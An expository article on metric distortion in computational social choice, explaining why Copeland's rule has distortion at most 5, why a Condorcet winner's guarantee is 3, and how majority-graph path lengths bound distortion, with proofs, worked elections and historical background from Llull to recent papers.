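# Copeland's rule, Condorcet winners and metric distortion: what pairwise majorities guarantee when voters' cardinal preferences are unknown

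## What does distortion measure, and what does Copeland's rule do?

Copeland's rule chooses a single winner from voters' rankings of the candidates. It compares every pair of candidates, gives each contest to the one more voters rank higher, and elects the candidate who wins the most contests. Metric distortion measures how much worse a voting rule's winner can be for the voters as a whole than the best candidate, when nobody knows how strong the voters' preferences are. Economists and computer scientists who study voting rules as algorithms, a field called computational social choice, began working on metric distortion in 2015. Copeland's rule was the first rule proved to have an upper limit on its distortion that doesn't depend on the number of voters or candidates.

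### Order without strength

Suppose two voters, Ana and Ben, must choose between candidates a and b. Ana ranks a above b, and Ben ranks b above a. All four are on a line, with a at 0 and b at 2, and the distance between a voter and a candidate is the voter's loss if that candidate wins. If Ana is at a and Ben is at the midpoint, their total loss is 0 + 1 = 1 if a wins and 2 + 1 = 3 if b wins. If Ana is instead at the midpoint and Ben is at b, their total loss is 3 if a wins and 1 if b wins.

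The ballots are identical in the two cases. (A voter at the midpoint is indifferent and may rank either candidate first; moving that voter slightly towards the candidate they rank first removes the tie and barely changes the totals.) *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses an election like this one to show how much worse the outcome can be when a rule has only the ballots to go on. Whichever candidate the rule picks, the other's total distance from the voters may be a third as large. Tossing a coin helps somewhat, since the expected total is then 2 in both cases, against a best possible total of 1.

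*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives a mainly cognitive reason for not asking voters for numbers. People can rank options far more easily than they can attach a value to each, and they may not know their own values at all. An older concern is whether one person's losses can sensibly be added to another's. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015), which founded the metric approach, grants that such comparisons make no sense in some settings, and distortion is meant for the settings where they do.

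### Distance, social cost and the formula

Let d(i, X) be the distance from voter i to candidate X, which is also the cost to i if X wins. The distance might reflect how far apart two sets of beliefs lie, or how many issues a voter and a candidate disagree on. The social cost of X, written SC(X, d), is the sum of d(i, X) over all voters, and lower is better. A metric, meaning an assignment of distances, is consistent with an election if every voter ranks nearer candidates above farther ones, with ties broken either way. The distortion of a voting rule f is then

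$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup_{E}\ \sup_{d\ \text{consistent with}\ E}\ \frac{SC(f(E),\,d)}{\min_{X} SC(X,\,d)}$$

Here E ranges over elections of every size, and f(E) is the winner under f. The "sup" is the largest value that the ratio reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Doubling every distance leaves the ratio unchanged, so the unit of distance does not matter. A deterministic rule selects one winner. For a randomised rule, which returns a lottery over candidates, the expected social cost replaces SC(f(E), d). Ana and Ben's election shows that no deterministic rule has a distortion below 3.

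Distortion is a severe worst-case measure. A rule with distortion 5 may do far better in most elections, but in every election, however the voters and candidates are placed, its winner's total distance from the voters is at most five times that of the best candidate. Cai and colleagues stress that the appeal lies mainly in a guarantee that holds for every placement, rather than in any particular one.

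The only assumption about costs is the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. One voter's distances to two candidates therefore limit how much any other voter's costs for them can differ. If Ana is at distance 1 from both a and b, then a and b are at most 2 apart, so no other voter's costs for a and b can differ by more than 2. Without this limit, a few voters could have an enormous stake in the outcome that didn't show up in their ballots, and no deterministic rule could guarantee a bound on distortion.

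Anshelevich and colleagues note that every possible set of rankings fits some metric, so the assumption doesn't rule out any elections. To construct such a metric with m candidates, set the distance between each voter and the candidate she ranks kth to 1 + k/m, and the distance between any two voters or any two candidates to 2. Every distance then lies between 1 and 2, so any detour through a third point has length at least 2, and the triangle inequality holds.

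### Majorities and cycles

Candidate a beats candidate b in a pairwise majority vote if more than half of the voters rank a above b. The majority graph shows these results with an arrow from a to b whenever a beats b. A candidate who beats every other candidate is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who argued that such a candidate should win. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

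There can be at most one Condorcet winner, and there may be none. Take three voters with these rankings, from best to worst:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking does not. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Cycles cannot arise if voters' preferences are single-peaked along one dimension, such as left to right, where each voter has an ideal point and likes candidates less the further they lie from it on either side. Metric distortion allows any metric space, so a rule must be able to choose a winner even when there is a cycle.

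### Copeland's rule on a small election

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an election with 21 voters and four candidates that shows how the count works.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Each row of the next table shows how many voters rank the row's candidate above each of the others. With 21 voters, 11 are enough to win a pairwise contest.

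| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 3 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 1 |

Copeland's rule elects C, who is also the Condorcet winner. The rule is Condorcet-consistent, meaning it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, because that candidate wins all m − 1 contests and every other candidate loses at least one. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, would elect A, who has the most first places with eight, even though 13 voters put A last.

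The rule earns its keep when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank five candidates as follows:

- a, b, c, d, e
- d, b, e, a, c
- c, e, a, d, b

Candidate a beats b, c and d but loses to e. Candidates b, c and d each win two contests, and e beats only a. Copeland's rule elects a, who has three wins, despite the loss to e. If no pairwise contest is tied, a candidate who loses a contest can be the sole Copeland winner only when there are at least five candidates. With four candidates there are six contests, so if nobody wins three, at least two candidates share the lead with two wins each, and the rule needs a tie-break.

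Versions of Copeland's rule score ties differently. According to *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008), most authors give both candidates half a point for a tie, and some give them nothing. The medieval version gave each a full point. The choice can decide an election. A candidate with two wins and a defeat always scores 2, while a rival with one win and two ties scores 1, 2 or 3, depending on the convention. The 2015 distortion paper counts only outright wins.

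The 21 ballots reveal very little about which candidate is best. The eight voters who favour A could be exactly at A, two units from each of the other candidates, with the remaining 13 voters at distance 1 from every candidate. These distances fit the ballots, with ties broken as needed. A then has a social cost of 13, and B, C and D each have a social cost of 13 + 16 = 29. The Condorcet winner's social cost is therefore more than twice that of a candidate who lost every contest. But if C's six supporters are at C instead, and the other 15 voters are at distance 1 from every candidate, C is best, with a social cost of 15 against 27 for each of the others.

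The same construction shows that B could be optimal. The ballots rule out only D as the sole optimum, because all 21 voters prefer B to D. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl prove that, in general, any candidate could be optimal unless some other candidate ranks higher on every ballot. No rule can therefore guarantee finding the best candidate from rankings alone, so the sensible question is how far from the best its choice can be.

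### Three levels of information

Copeland's rule uses little of the information in voters' rankings because it ignores the size of each majority. In the election above, B's 21–0 victory over D and C's 11–10 victory over B each count as one win. If one voter who ranks C directly above B swapped the two, B would become the Condorcet winner.

In 1977 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses his classes to organise results on distortion. A majority-only rule, which Fishburn called C1, uses only who wins each pairwise vote; Copeland's rule is one. A margin-based rule, or C2, uses only the share of voters on each side of every pairwise vote. The Borda count is margin-based because a candidate's score equals their total votes across all the pairwise contests,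 although it is usually described as a points system, with three points for a first place among four candidates, two for a second and so on. In the 21-voter election B gets 13 + 10 + 21 = 44 and C gets 13 + 11 + 14 = 38, so the Borda count elects B where Copeland's rule elects C.

Full rankings contain more information than any table of pairwise votes. Suppose that in one election, one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a. In a second election, one voter ranks a, c, b and the other ranks b, c, a. Every pairwise vote in both elections is a 1–1 tie, so a margin-based rule must treat the two elections alike. But b is a voter's first choice only in the second election. Plurality voting, which counts first choices, therefore gives different results in the two elections and is not margin-based.

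There are practical reasons to use pairwise results instead of full rankings. Ten candidates form 45 pairs but allow 3,628,800 different rankings. Charikar and colleagues point out that an organiser can estimate the pairwise results by asking randomly chosen voters about two candidates at a time, so nobody has to rank them all. They add that developers of language models now gather human preferences over outputs in much the same way. One of the main questions in the field is how much distortion increases when a rule uses only pairwise results.

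### Where the rule and the measure come from

Ramon Llull, a Catalan philosopher and missionary born in 1232, described Copeland's rule about seven centuries before it got its name. He wanted a way to elect abbots, abbesses and bishops that would choose the worthiest person and prevent fraud. He explains the count most clearly in *Artifitium electionis personarum*, which scholars date to between 1274 and 1283 and which Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) published in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. The electors are also the candidates. Two of them leave the hall, the others say under oath which of the two is worthier, and a clerk puts a dot beside the winner's letter, or beside both letters if the vote is tied. The person with the most dots wins. With 16 electors this takes 120 votes, and Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that the election would have lasted 10 to 20 hours.

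Llull's later tract, finished in Paris on 1 July 1299, describes an elimination contest in which the loser of each vote drops out and the winner faces the next candidate, so 16 candidates need only 15 votes. Writers often mistakenly trace Copeland's rule to this tract, which is understandable because the earlier text had no printed edition until 2001. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, also says that Llull began with exhaustive comparisons and moved to elimination later.

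Neither method caught on in the medieval Church, and both were long forgotten. The American mathematician Arthur Copeland independently devised the pairwise count and presented it at a University of Michigan seminar in 1951.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion much later, in 2006, for voters with hidden utilities, which are numbers for how much they value each candidate and need not behave like distances. In that setting, guarantees either weakened as candidates were added or did not exist. In 2015, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl replaced the utilities with distances, drawing on a long tradition in political science of modelling voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions. They proved that, with this change, the total distance from voters to the winner under Copeland's rule is at most five times the smallest total for any candidate.

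## How good is a Condorcet winner guaranteed to be?

The factor of five for Copeland's rule is needed only when there is no Condorcet winner. When there is one, the rule elects that candidate, whose social cost is at most three times the lowest. The factor of three comes from a bound on a single pairwise contest, where the maximum ratio of one candidate's social cost to the other's falls as the share of voters who prefer the first candidate rises.

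### The bound for one contest

Suppose that a share p of the n voters prefer candidate w to candidate o. Then, under every consistent metric,

$$SC(w)\le\left(\frac{2}{p}-1\right)SC(o)$$

Anshelevich and colleagues proved this in 2015, and *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026) gives a short proof that covers it. Let D be the distance between w and o, and call the voters who prefer w to o the supporters of w.

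1. A supporter i of w is at least as near to w as to o, so d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o). By the triangle inequality, D ≤ d(i, w) + d(i, o) ≤ 2d(i, o). Every supporter of w is therefore at least D/2 away from o.
2. There are pn supporters, so SC(o) ≥ pn × D/2. Rearranging gives D ≤ 2SC(o)/(pn).
3. If w replaces o, no supporter's cost goes up. Each of the other (1 − p)n voters pays at most D more, because d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + D. Hence SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (1 − p)nD.
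4. Putting the limit on D from step 2 into step 3 gives SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (2(1 − p)/p) × SC(o), which equals (2/p − 1) × SC(o).

The guarantee depends mainly on step 1. Voters who prefer w to o can be close to o only if w is also close to o. So if the two candidates are far apart, all of w's supporters are far from o, which limits how much better o can be overall.

| Share who prefer w to o | SC(w) is at most |
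|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × SC(o) |
| 0.6 | 2.33 × SC(o) |
| 2/3 | 2 × SC(o) |
| 0.75 | 1.67 × SC(o) |

More than half the voters prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival, so the bound is below 3 against every rival, including the best candidate if that is one of them. The narrowest victory sets the overall guarantee. In the 21-voter election above, C beat A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. C's cost is therefore at most 29/13 ≈ 2.23 times A's, 31/11 ≈ 2.82 times B's and twice D's, which makes it at most 2.82 times the lowest cost.

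The formula also works for shares below one half, but the guarantees are weaker. With m candidates, at least 1/m of the voters rank the plurality winner first, and so prefer them to any given rival. Setting p = 1/m gives a bound of 2m − 1, or 19 with ten candidates, and Anshelevich and colleagues found elections in which plurality voting does this badly. The bound for a Condorcet winner is 3 however many candidates there are.

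Chen (2020) gets the factor of three another way in *Computational Social Choice*, the notes of a Stanford course taught by Ashish Goel. The proof pairs each voter i who prefers o with a different voter j who prefers w, which is possible because w has a majority. By the triangle inequality, d(i, w) is at most d(i, o) + d(o, j) + d(j, w), which is at most d(i, o) + 2d(j, o) because j prefers w. Replacing o with w therefore increases i's distance from the chosen candidate by at most 2d(j, o). Since no two voters share a partner, the total increase is at most 2SC(o).

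### A lukewarm majority against a committed minority

An example on a line is enough to reach the bound. Candidate o is at 0 and candidate w is at 2, with 49 voters at 0 and 51 at the midpoint, 1. The 51 voters are indifferent, so they may all rank w first, and w then wins by 51 to 49. The social cost of w is 49 × 2 + 51 × 1 = 149, and that of o is 51. The ratio is 149/51 ≈ 2.92, which equals the bound, 2/0.51 − 1.

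Every inequality in the proof is an equality here, because each supporter of w is exactly half the w–o distance from o, and each of the other voters is farther from w than from o by the full w–o distance. With a share p of the voters at the midpoint and the rest at o, the average distance is 2 − p to w and p to o, so the same layout reaches the bound for any p.

The loss is this large because the majority is nearly indifferent between the two candidates, while the minority prefers o as strongly as the distances allow. If the 51 voters move to 1.5, the total distance is 76.5 to o and 123.5 to w, and the ratio drops to 1.61. If they move all the way to w, the total distance is 102 to o and 98 to w, so the majority has chosen the better candidate.

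Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, call a voter α-decisive if the distance to her favourite is at most α times the distance to her second choice. When α is 0, every voter is located at her favourite. With two candidates, majority voting has a distortion of 1 + 2α, so it always finds the best candidate when α is 0. This result does not by itself imply that a Condorcet winner is a safe choice among more candidates when voters feel strongly about their favourites.

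With more candidates, this protection disappears. A voter may strongly prefer a third candidate and still be indifferent between w and o. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, use such voters to show that a Condorcet winner's guarantee approaches 3 as candidates are added, even when α is 0. In one version of their construction, w and o are 2 apart, with three voters at w and k voters at o. Another k voters each have a candidate of their own at their location. These k locations are at distance 1 from both w and o and 2 from each other, and the voters there rank w above o.

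Candidate w beats o by k + 3 votes to k, and beats each of the others by k + 2 to k + 1, so w is the Condorcet winner. But the voters' total distance to w is 3k, while their total distance to o is k + 6. With 100 candidates, k is 98 and the totals are 294 and 104, a ratio of 2.83.

The examples so far use specially chosen elections, and in other elections the full ballots may imply a better guarantee than 2/p − 1. Peters's results limit how much better it can be. In any election with candidates w and o, each voter could be at distance 1 from o and from every candidate she ranks above o, and at distance 3 from every candidate she ranks below o. Any two candidates are then 2 apart, as are any two voters. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality and fit all the ballots. If a share p of the voters rank w above o, the voters' average distance is 1 from o and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from w.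 A candidate who narrowly beats another could therefore be almost twice as far from the voters on average, whatever else is on the ballots.

In the 21-voter election, the worst case for C is between 2.23 and 2.82. The lower bound comes from the first set of distances given for that election, which made A's cost 13 and C's 29. That is the largest ratio the 13–8 result allows.

### No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3

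Ana and Ben's two-voter election shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, and the same argument works for any even number of voters split equally between two candidates. To avoid ties in distance, Anshelevich and colleagues move the midpoint voters a distance ε towards the winner. The ratio is then (3 − ε)/(1 + ε), which approaches 3 as ε shrinks to 0.

An exactly even split is unusual, but excluding it would not improve the guarantee. With 101 voters divided 51 to 50, the total distance from voters to the majority's choice can be 151/51 ≈ 2.96 times their total distance to the other candidate. If the minority's candidate is chosen instead, that candidate's total can be 3.04 times the other's. Both ratios approach 3 as the number of voters grows with the margin fixed at one vote.

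Asking for full rankings wouldn't help either, because with two candidates a ranking contains only the pairwise vote. Adding more candidates wouldn't help, because they can be so far from everyone that they come last on every ballot, and a rule that elected one of them would do even worse.

The lower bound therefore applies to every deterministic rule, including those that can use voters' complete rankings. Some of those rules guarantee a distortion of at most 3 in every election, and *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) describes the deterministic case as settled.

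### What Condorcet-consistent rules have in common

No deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3 across all elections, and a Condorcet winner's total distance from the voters is at most 3 times that of the best candidate. Gkatzelis and colleagues conclude that any deterministic rule can be made Condorcet-consistent without increasing its distortion, by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise following the original rule. The argument doesn't carry over to lotteries, whose distortion can be below 3, because requiring Condorcet consistency raises the lowest distortion they can guarantee.

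Condorcet-consistent rules all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so their distortion can differ only in elections without one. If no pairwise contest is tied, every candidate in such an election loses to some other candidate, so there is a majority cycle.

In such elections the best candidate, o, may beat the elected candidate, w, and the bound from that contest alone is then weaker than 3. If w beats some candidate y and y beats o, applying the factor-of-3 bound to each contest shows that w's social cost is less than 9 times o's. Chen's notes use this as an easy first bound for Copeland's rule. Lowering it from 9 to 5 requires a closer look at the voters involved.

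Research on where to build a facility, such as a school, shows how bad the outcome can be when there is no Condorcet winner. *How bad can a voting location be* (1986) considers users who live on a road network and each want the facility close by. If every location loses to some other location, a natural compromise is the one whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin. But on some networks, every location has a rival that all but one of the n users prefer. The average distance to the compromise location can then be n − 1 times the lowest possible.

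A Condorcet winner is thus sufficient for a distortion guarantee of 3, but not necessary. Charikar and colleagues suggest thinking of a candidate with distortion 3 as a relaxed version of a Condorcet winner. Every election has such a candidate, even if it has no Condorcet winner, but majority results alone may not be enough to find one.

### When there must be a Condorcet winner

If the voters and candidates are on a line, the number of voters is odd, and no voter is equally far from two candidates, there is always a Condorcet winner. The median voter has as many voters on her left as on her right. Let x be her favourite candidate and y any candidate to the right of x. The median voter is nearer to x than to y, so she and everyone on her left are to the left of the midpoint between x and y. They are more than half of the voters, and they all prefer x to y. By symmetry, x also beats every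 candidate to its left, so x is the Condorcet winner.

The argument uses only the median voter's preference for x over y, so it applies to any pair of candidates. Every majority result therefore agrees with her ranking. A cycle is impossible, and ranking all the candidates by their number of wins under Copeland's rule would reproduce her ballot.

Single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner even if they don't come from distances, as when a voter dislikes a small step to the left more than a large step to the right. Order the voters by the position of their favourites, and let x be the favourite of the voter in the middle. Everyone whose favourite is x or further left prefers x to any candidate on the right of x, and they form a majority. By the same argument, a majority prefers x to any candidate on its left, so x is a Condorcet winner.

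Single-crossing preferences also rule out cycles. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. As *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (2024) points out, strict preferences that come from distances on a line are both single-peaked and single-crossing.

With an even number of voters, a tie may leave an election on a line without a Condorcet winner, as in Ana and Ben's case. There is still a candidate who beats or ties with every other, whom Anshelevich and Postl call a weak Condorcet winner. The bound for one contest requires only half of the voters to prefer the candidate, so a weak Condorcet winner's social cost is also at most 3 times the optimum.

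Cycles can occur again in two dimensions. For example, suppose candidates a, b and c are equally spaced around a circle. One voter is a quarter of the way along the arc from a to b, another is a quarter of the way from b to c, and a third is a quarter of the way from c to a. Their rankings produce Condorcet's paradox. Allowing more candidates makes a Condorcet winner less likely to exist. If voters can choose any point in the space, a Condorcet winner "rarely exists", according to Filtser and Filtser's *Condorcet Relaxation In Spatial Voting*.

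Some elections have no Condorcet winner, but every election with at least five candidates has a group of five such that, for every candidate outside it, at least 53.4% of voters prefer some member of the group. Peters's proof of the bound for one pairwise contest also works for a group, if each voter's cost is the distance to the nearest member. Peters concludes that the group's social cost is at most 2.74 times that of the best single candidate. This is weaker than the same guarantee for a single winner, because it ignores each voter's distance to the other four members.

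### Why a line does not improve the guarantee

Placing voters and candidates on a line guarantees a Condorcet winner but leaves the factor at 3, because the example with 49 and 51 voters is itself on a line. The problem in that example is the gap between the candidates. A third candidate at the midpoint, where the 51 voters are, would win every contest and have a social cost of 49, lower than o's 51. Without such a candidate, the majority has to choose between two options it finds almost equally good, and its slight preference decides an outcome that matters a great deal to the other 49.

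Majority voting does much better when every point on the line is a candidate, because the median voter's position is then a Condorcet winner and also has the lowest total distance. *Outcomes of voting and planning in single facility location problems* (1985) extends this result to facilities on a cactus, a road network in which any two loops share at most one point. If a cactus has a location that no majority would reject in favour of another, that location also minimises the total distance to the users.

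Knowing that everyone is on a line does narrow the search for the best candidate. Anshelevich and Postl prove that the best candidate must be the median voter's favourite, x, or one of the two candidates next to x, which we call y on the left and z on the right. Everyone who prefers z to x is to the right of x, so y is farther from each of them than x is, by the full distance between x and y. Voters who prefer y to x are closer to y by at most that distance, and nobody else is closer to y than to x. So if at least as many voters prefer z to x as prefer y to x, then y cannot be better than x. If at least as many prefer y to x as prefer z to x, then z cannot be better than x.

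At most two candidates remain, and we cannot always tell from the ballots which of them is better. The voters may be split almost evenly between the two, with only one side nearly indifferent. Choosing between them with a deterministic rule is then the same problem as in Ana and Ben's election. Anshelevich and Postl show that a lottery over the two remaining candidates reduces the distortion on a line to 2.

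## Why is Copeland's rule never worse than five times the optimum, and can majority results alone do better?

In an election without a Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner w may lose to the best candidate o by a wide margin, and the bound from that contest alone is then very weak. If only 1 voter in 101 prefers w to o, the formula 2/p − 1 allows w's social cost to be 201 times o's. The guarantee of five comes from two other contests. Whenever w loses to o, w beats or ties some third candidate y, who beats or ties o. These two results limit how close o can be to the voters.

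### A Copeland winner reaches every rival in two steps

Suppose that w is a Copeland winner and that o beats w. If o also beat every candidate that w beats or ties with, o would have a win for each of them plus its win over w, and so a higher score than w. No candidate can score higher than a Copeland winner, so o must fail to beat some candidate y that w beats or ties with. This means that y beats or ties with o.

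The argument holds whether a tie earns no points, half a point or a full point. Chen gives it for an odd number of voters, where ties cannot occur. Anshelevich and colleagues credit the property to the economist Hervé Moulin, who published it in 1986.

The bound for one contest needs only half of the voters to prefer the winner, so it also covers ties. Kempe (2020), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, therefore draws an arrow from x to y whenever at least half of the voters prefer x to y, so a tie produces an arrow in each direction. In this majority graph, a path of one or two arrows leads from a Copeland winner to every other candidate.

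The candidates with this property form the uncovered set. If there are no ties, o covers w when o beats w and also beats everyone whom w beats. The proof shows that no candidate covers a Copeland winner.

In the five-candidate election from the first section, for example, candidate a won with three victories, over b, c and d, but lost to e. Since b beats e, there is a path from a to e through b. The uncovered set can be much larger than the set of Copeland winners, and here it contains all five candidates. Even e, whose only win is over a, can reach b, c and d through a.

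### From nine to five

The two steps cannot both reach their factor-of-3 bounds in the same election, because they require different arrangements of voters. The limit of 9 from the previous section, which is the product of those bounds, can therefore be lowered. For y's total distance from the voters to be three times o's, about half of the voters must be at o and the rest midway between o and y. For w's total distance to be three times y's, about half of the voters must be at y.

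Frank and Lederer (2024), in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, give a short proof that takes this into account. It rests on one inequality. If at least half of the voters prefer w to y, then for any candidate o,

$$SC(w)\le SC(y)+2\,SC(o)$$

1. As in Chen's proof of the factor of three, pair each voter i who prefers y to w with a different voter j who prefers w to y.
2. Travel from i to w by way of o and j. The triangle inequality gives d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + d(j, o) + d(j, w).
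3. Since j prefers w to y, d(j, w) ≤ d(j, y). Travelling from j to y by way of o and i gives d(j, y) ≤ d(j, o) + d(i, o) + d(i, y).
4. Together these give d(i, w) ≤ d(i, y) + 2d(i, o) + 2d(j, o). Replacing y with w therefore costs i at most twice the pair's combined distance from o.
5. Voters who prefer w to y do not lose from the change. No voter belongs to more than one pair, so the total increase is at most 2SC(o).

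The inequality doesn't depend on how o fares against w or y. If y and o are the same candidate, it becomes SC(w) ≤ 3SC(o), which is the guarantee for a Condorcet winner. For a Copeland winner who reaches o by way of y, we already know that SC(y) ≤ 3SC(o), so

$$SC(w)\le SC(y)+2\,SC(o)\le 3\,SC(o)+2\,SC(o)=5\,SC(o)$$

The bound improves because the new inequality puts a tighter limit on the increase in social cost from y to w. Multiplying the two bounds allows an increase of 2SC(y), which could be as much as 6SC(o). The new inequality allows only 2SC(o), so the total is (3 + 2)SC(o) = 5SC(o) instead of (3 + 6)SC(o) = 9SC(o).

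Anshelevich and colleagues first proved the bound by looking at how far the voters must be from o. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) uses the same approach. A simplified version explains why the bound is 5 here but 3 for a Condorcet winner. Let D be the distance between w and o, and E the distance between y and o.

At least half of the voters prefer y to o, and each of them is at least E/2 from o. If E is at least D, each of these voters is at least D/2 from o, so the average distance from all voters to o is at least D/4.

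If E is smaller than D, we need both majorities:

- A voter who prefers y to o is at least E/2 from o.
- A voter who prefers w to y is at least (D − E)/2 from o. If she were any closer, y would be nearer to her than w.
- A voter who prefers w to y and y to o also prefers w to o, so she is at least D/2 from o, which is the sum of the other two distances.

At least half of the voters prefer y to o, and at least half prefer w to y. The average distance to o is therefore at least half of E/2 plus half of (D − E)/2, which is again D/4.

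Replacing o with w adds at most D to any voter's cost, and D is at most four times the average distance to o. So the average distance to w is at most 1 + 4 = 5 times the average distance to o.

When w beats o directly, the average distance to o is also at least D/4, but at least half of the voters are no farther from w than from o, so the factor is only 3. When a Copeland winner loses to o, there may be almost no voters who prefer the winner, and nearly every voter may be farther from the winner than from o by the full D.

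Kempe criticises earlier proofs for their intricate case distinctions and offers a method that avoids distances altogether. For a given set of ballots, finding the distances that make w as bad as possible compared with o is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a counterpart, its dual, and any solution to the dual sets an upper limit on the answer to the original problem.

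Kempe shows how to find such solutions by moving units around. Each voter starts with one unit at w, and every unit must end at o. A voter can move units from one candidate to another whom she ranks lower, and voters can hand units to each other. Each voter's total is the number of units she hands over, plus the number she receives, plus the number she brings to o. The ratio of w's social cost to o's is at most the largest of these totals.

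If w beats o directly, each voter who prefers o passes her unit to a partner who prefers w. The partner brings two units to o, her own and the one she received. Her charge is 3, one for the unit received and two for the units brought to o. If the units have to go through y, Kempe's method keeps every voter's charge to at most 5.

### An election that comes close to five

An example shows that the bound cannot be lowered. Candidates y, o and w are on a line at −2, 0 and 2. One hundred voters are on the line, and one more is off it, at distance 2 from all three candidates. As before, a voter equally distant from two candidates may rank either above the other.

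| Voters | Position | Ranking, best to worst | Distance to o | Distance to y | Distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | o, w, y | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | −1 | y, o, w | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | off the line | w, y, o | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Social cost** | | | **52** | **152** | **252** |

Candidate w beats y by 51 to 50, y beats o by 51 to 50, and o beats w by 100 to 1. These majorities form a cycle in which each candidate has one win, so Copeland's rule may elect w, depending on the tie-break. The social cost of w is 252/52 ≈ 4.85 times that of o.

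Both narrow victories depend on indifferent voters. The 50 voters at o are equally far from w and y, and the 50 voters at −1 are equally far from y and o. The voter off the line then decides both contests. In the contest between w and o, the 100 voters on the line all strongly prefer o, but Copeland's rule counts that result as one win, just like the other two.

With k voters in each of the two large groups, w's social cost is 5k + 2 and o's is k + 2. The ratio is 4.98 when k is 500 and approaches 5 as k grows.

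A metric need not follow ordinary geometry, so the voter off the line can be at distance 2 from all three candidates. In ordinary geometry this would be impossible, because the only point at distance 2 from both −2 and 2 is 0, where o is. But the distance between two points on a plane could instead be the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between them. A voter at height 2 directly above o is then at distance 2 from all three candidates. Distances would work this way if people judged candidates only by the issue on which they disagreed most.

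*Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2016) gives another way to check such examples. It proves that a table of distances between voters and candidates can be completed to a full metric if no voter's distance to a candidate exceeds the length of any detour through another candidate and then another voter. The largest distance in the table above is 3, from a voter at −1 to w. The shortest such detour goes to o, then to a voter at 0, then to w, and its length is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The other distances also meet the condition.

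Straight-line distances on a plane also allow ratios close to 5. In this example, o moves slightly below the line, to (0, −0.1), while y and w stay at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The extra voter is far above them at (0, 30). She is 30.07 from w and y and 30.1 from o, so she can rank the candidates w, y, o. With 5,000 voters at o and 5,000 midway between y and o, w's social cost is about 4.97 times o's. Adding a second dimension is therefore enough to raise the limit to 5 from 3, its value on a line, where there is always at least a weak Condorcet winner.

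The ratio can be just as bad when Copeland's rule has a clear winner as it is in the cycle, where all three candidates have the same number of wins and a tie-break decides. Suppose that in the earlier five-candidate election a is at −2, e is at 0, and b, c and d are all at 2, with the three original voters at distance 2 from every candidate. We then add 500 voters at 0 who rank the candidates e, a, b, c, d, and 500 voters at 1 who rank them d, c, b, e, a. The two new groups disagree about every pair except a and e, so they cancel out in nine of the ten contests. In the tenth they all prefer e, who was already beating a, so every contest has the same result as before.

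Candidate a still has three wins and is the only Copeland winner, while e still has the fewest, with one. But a's social cost is 1,000 + 1,500 + 6 = 2,506, about 4.95 times e's social cost of 500 + 6 = 506.

### Counting steps in the majority graph

The proof of 5 can be extended to longer paths. The majority distance from w to o is the number of arrows on the shortest path from w to o in the majority graph. It is 0 if w and o are the same candidate, and infinite if there is no path. Frank and Lederer prove that if the majority distance from w to o is k, then under every consistent metric

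$$SC(w)\le(1+2k)\,SC(o)$$

The proof applies the inequality SC(w) ≤ SC(y) + 2SC(o) once for each arrow, starting with the arrow next to o and working back to w. Each arrow adds 2SC(o) to the bound. If we multiplied by 3 for each arrow instead, the bound would grow much faster.

| Majority distance from w to o | Limit on SC(w)/SC(o), adding 2 per step | Limit from multiplying by 3 per step |
|---|---|---|
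| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |

Kempe had already found the same upper bounds for chains of majority wins, and smaller ones for chains in which every majority is larger. Frank and Lederer add a matching lower bound. For any majority graph with a path from candidate w to candidate o, there are elections with that graph in which the ratio comes as close as we like to 1 + 2k.

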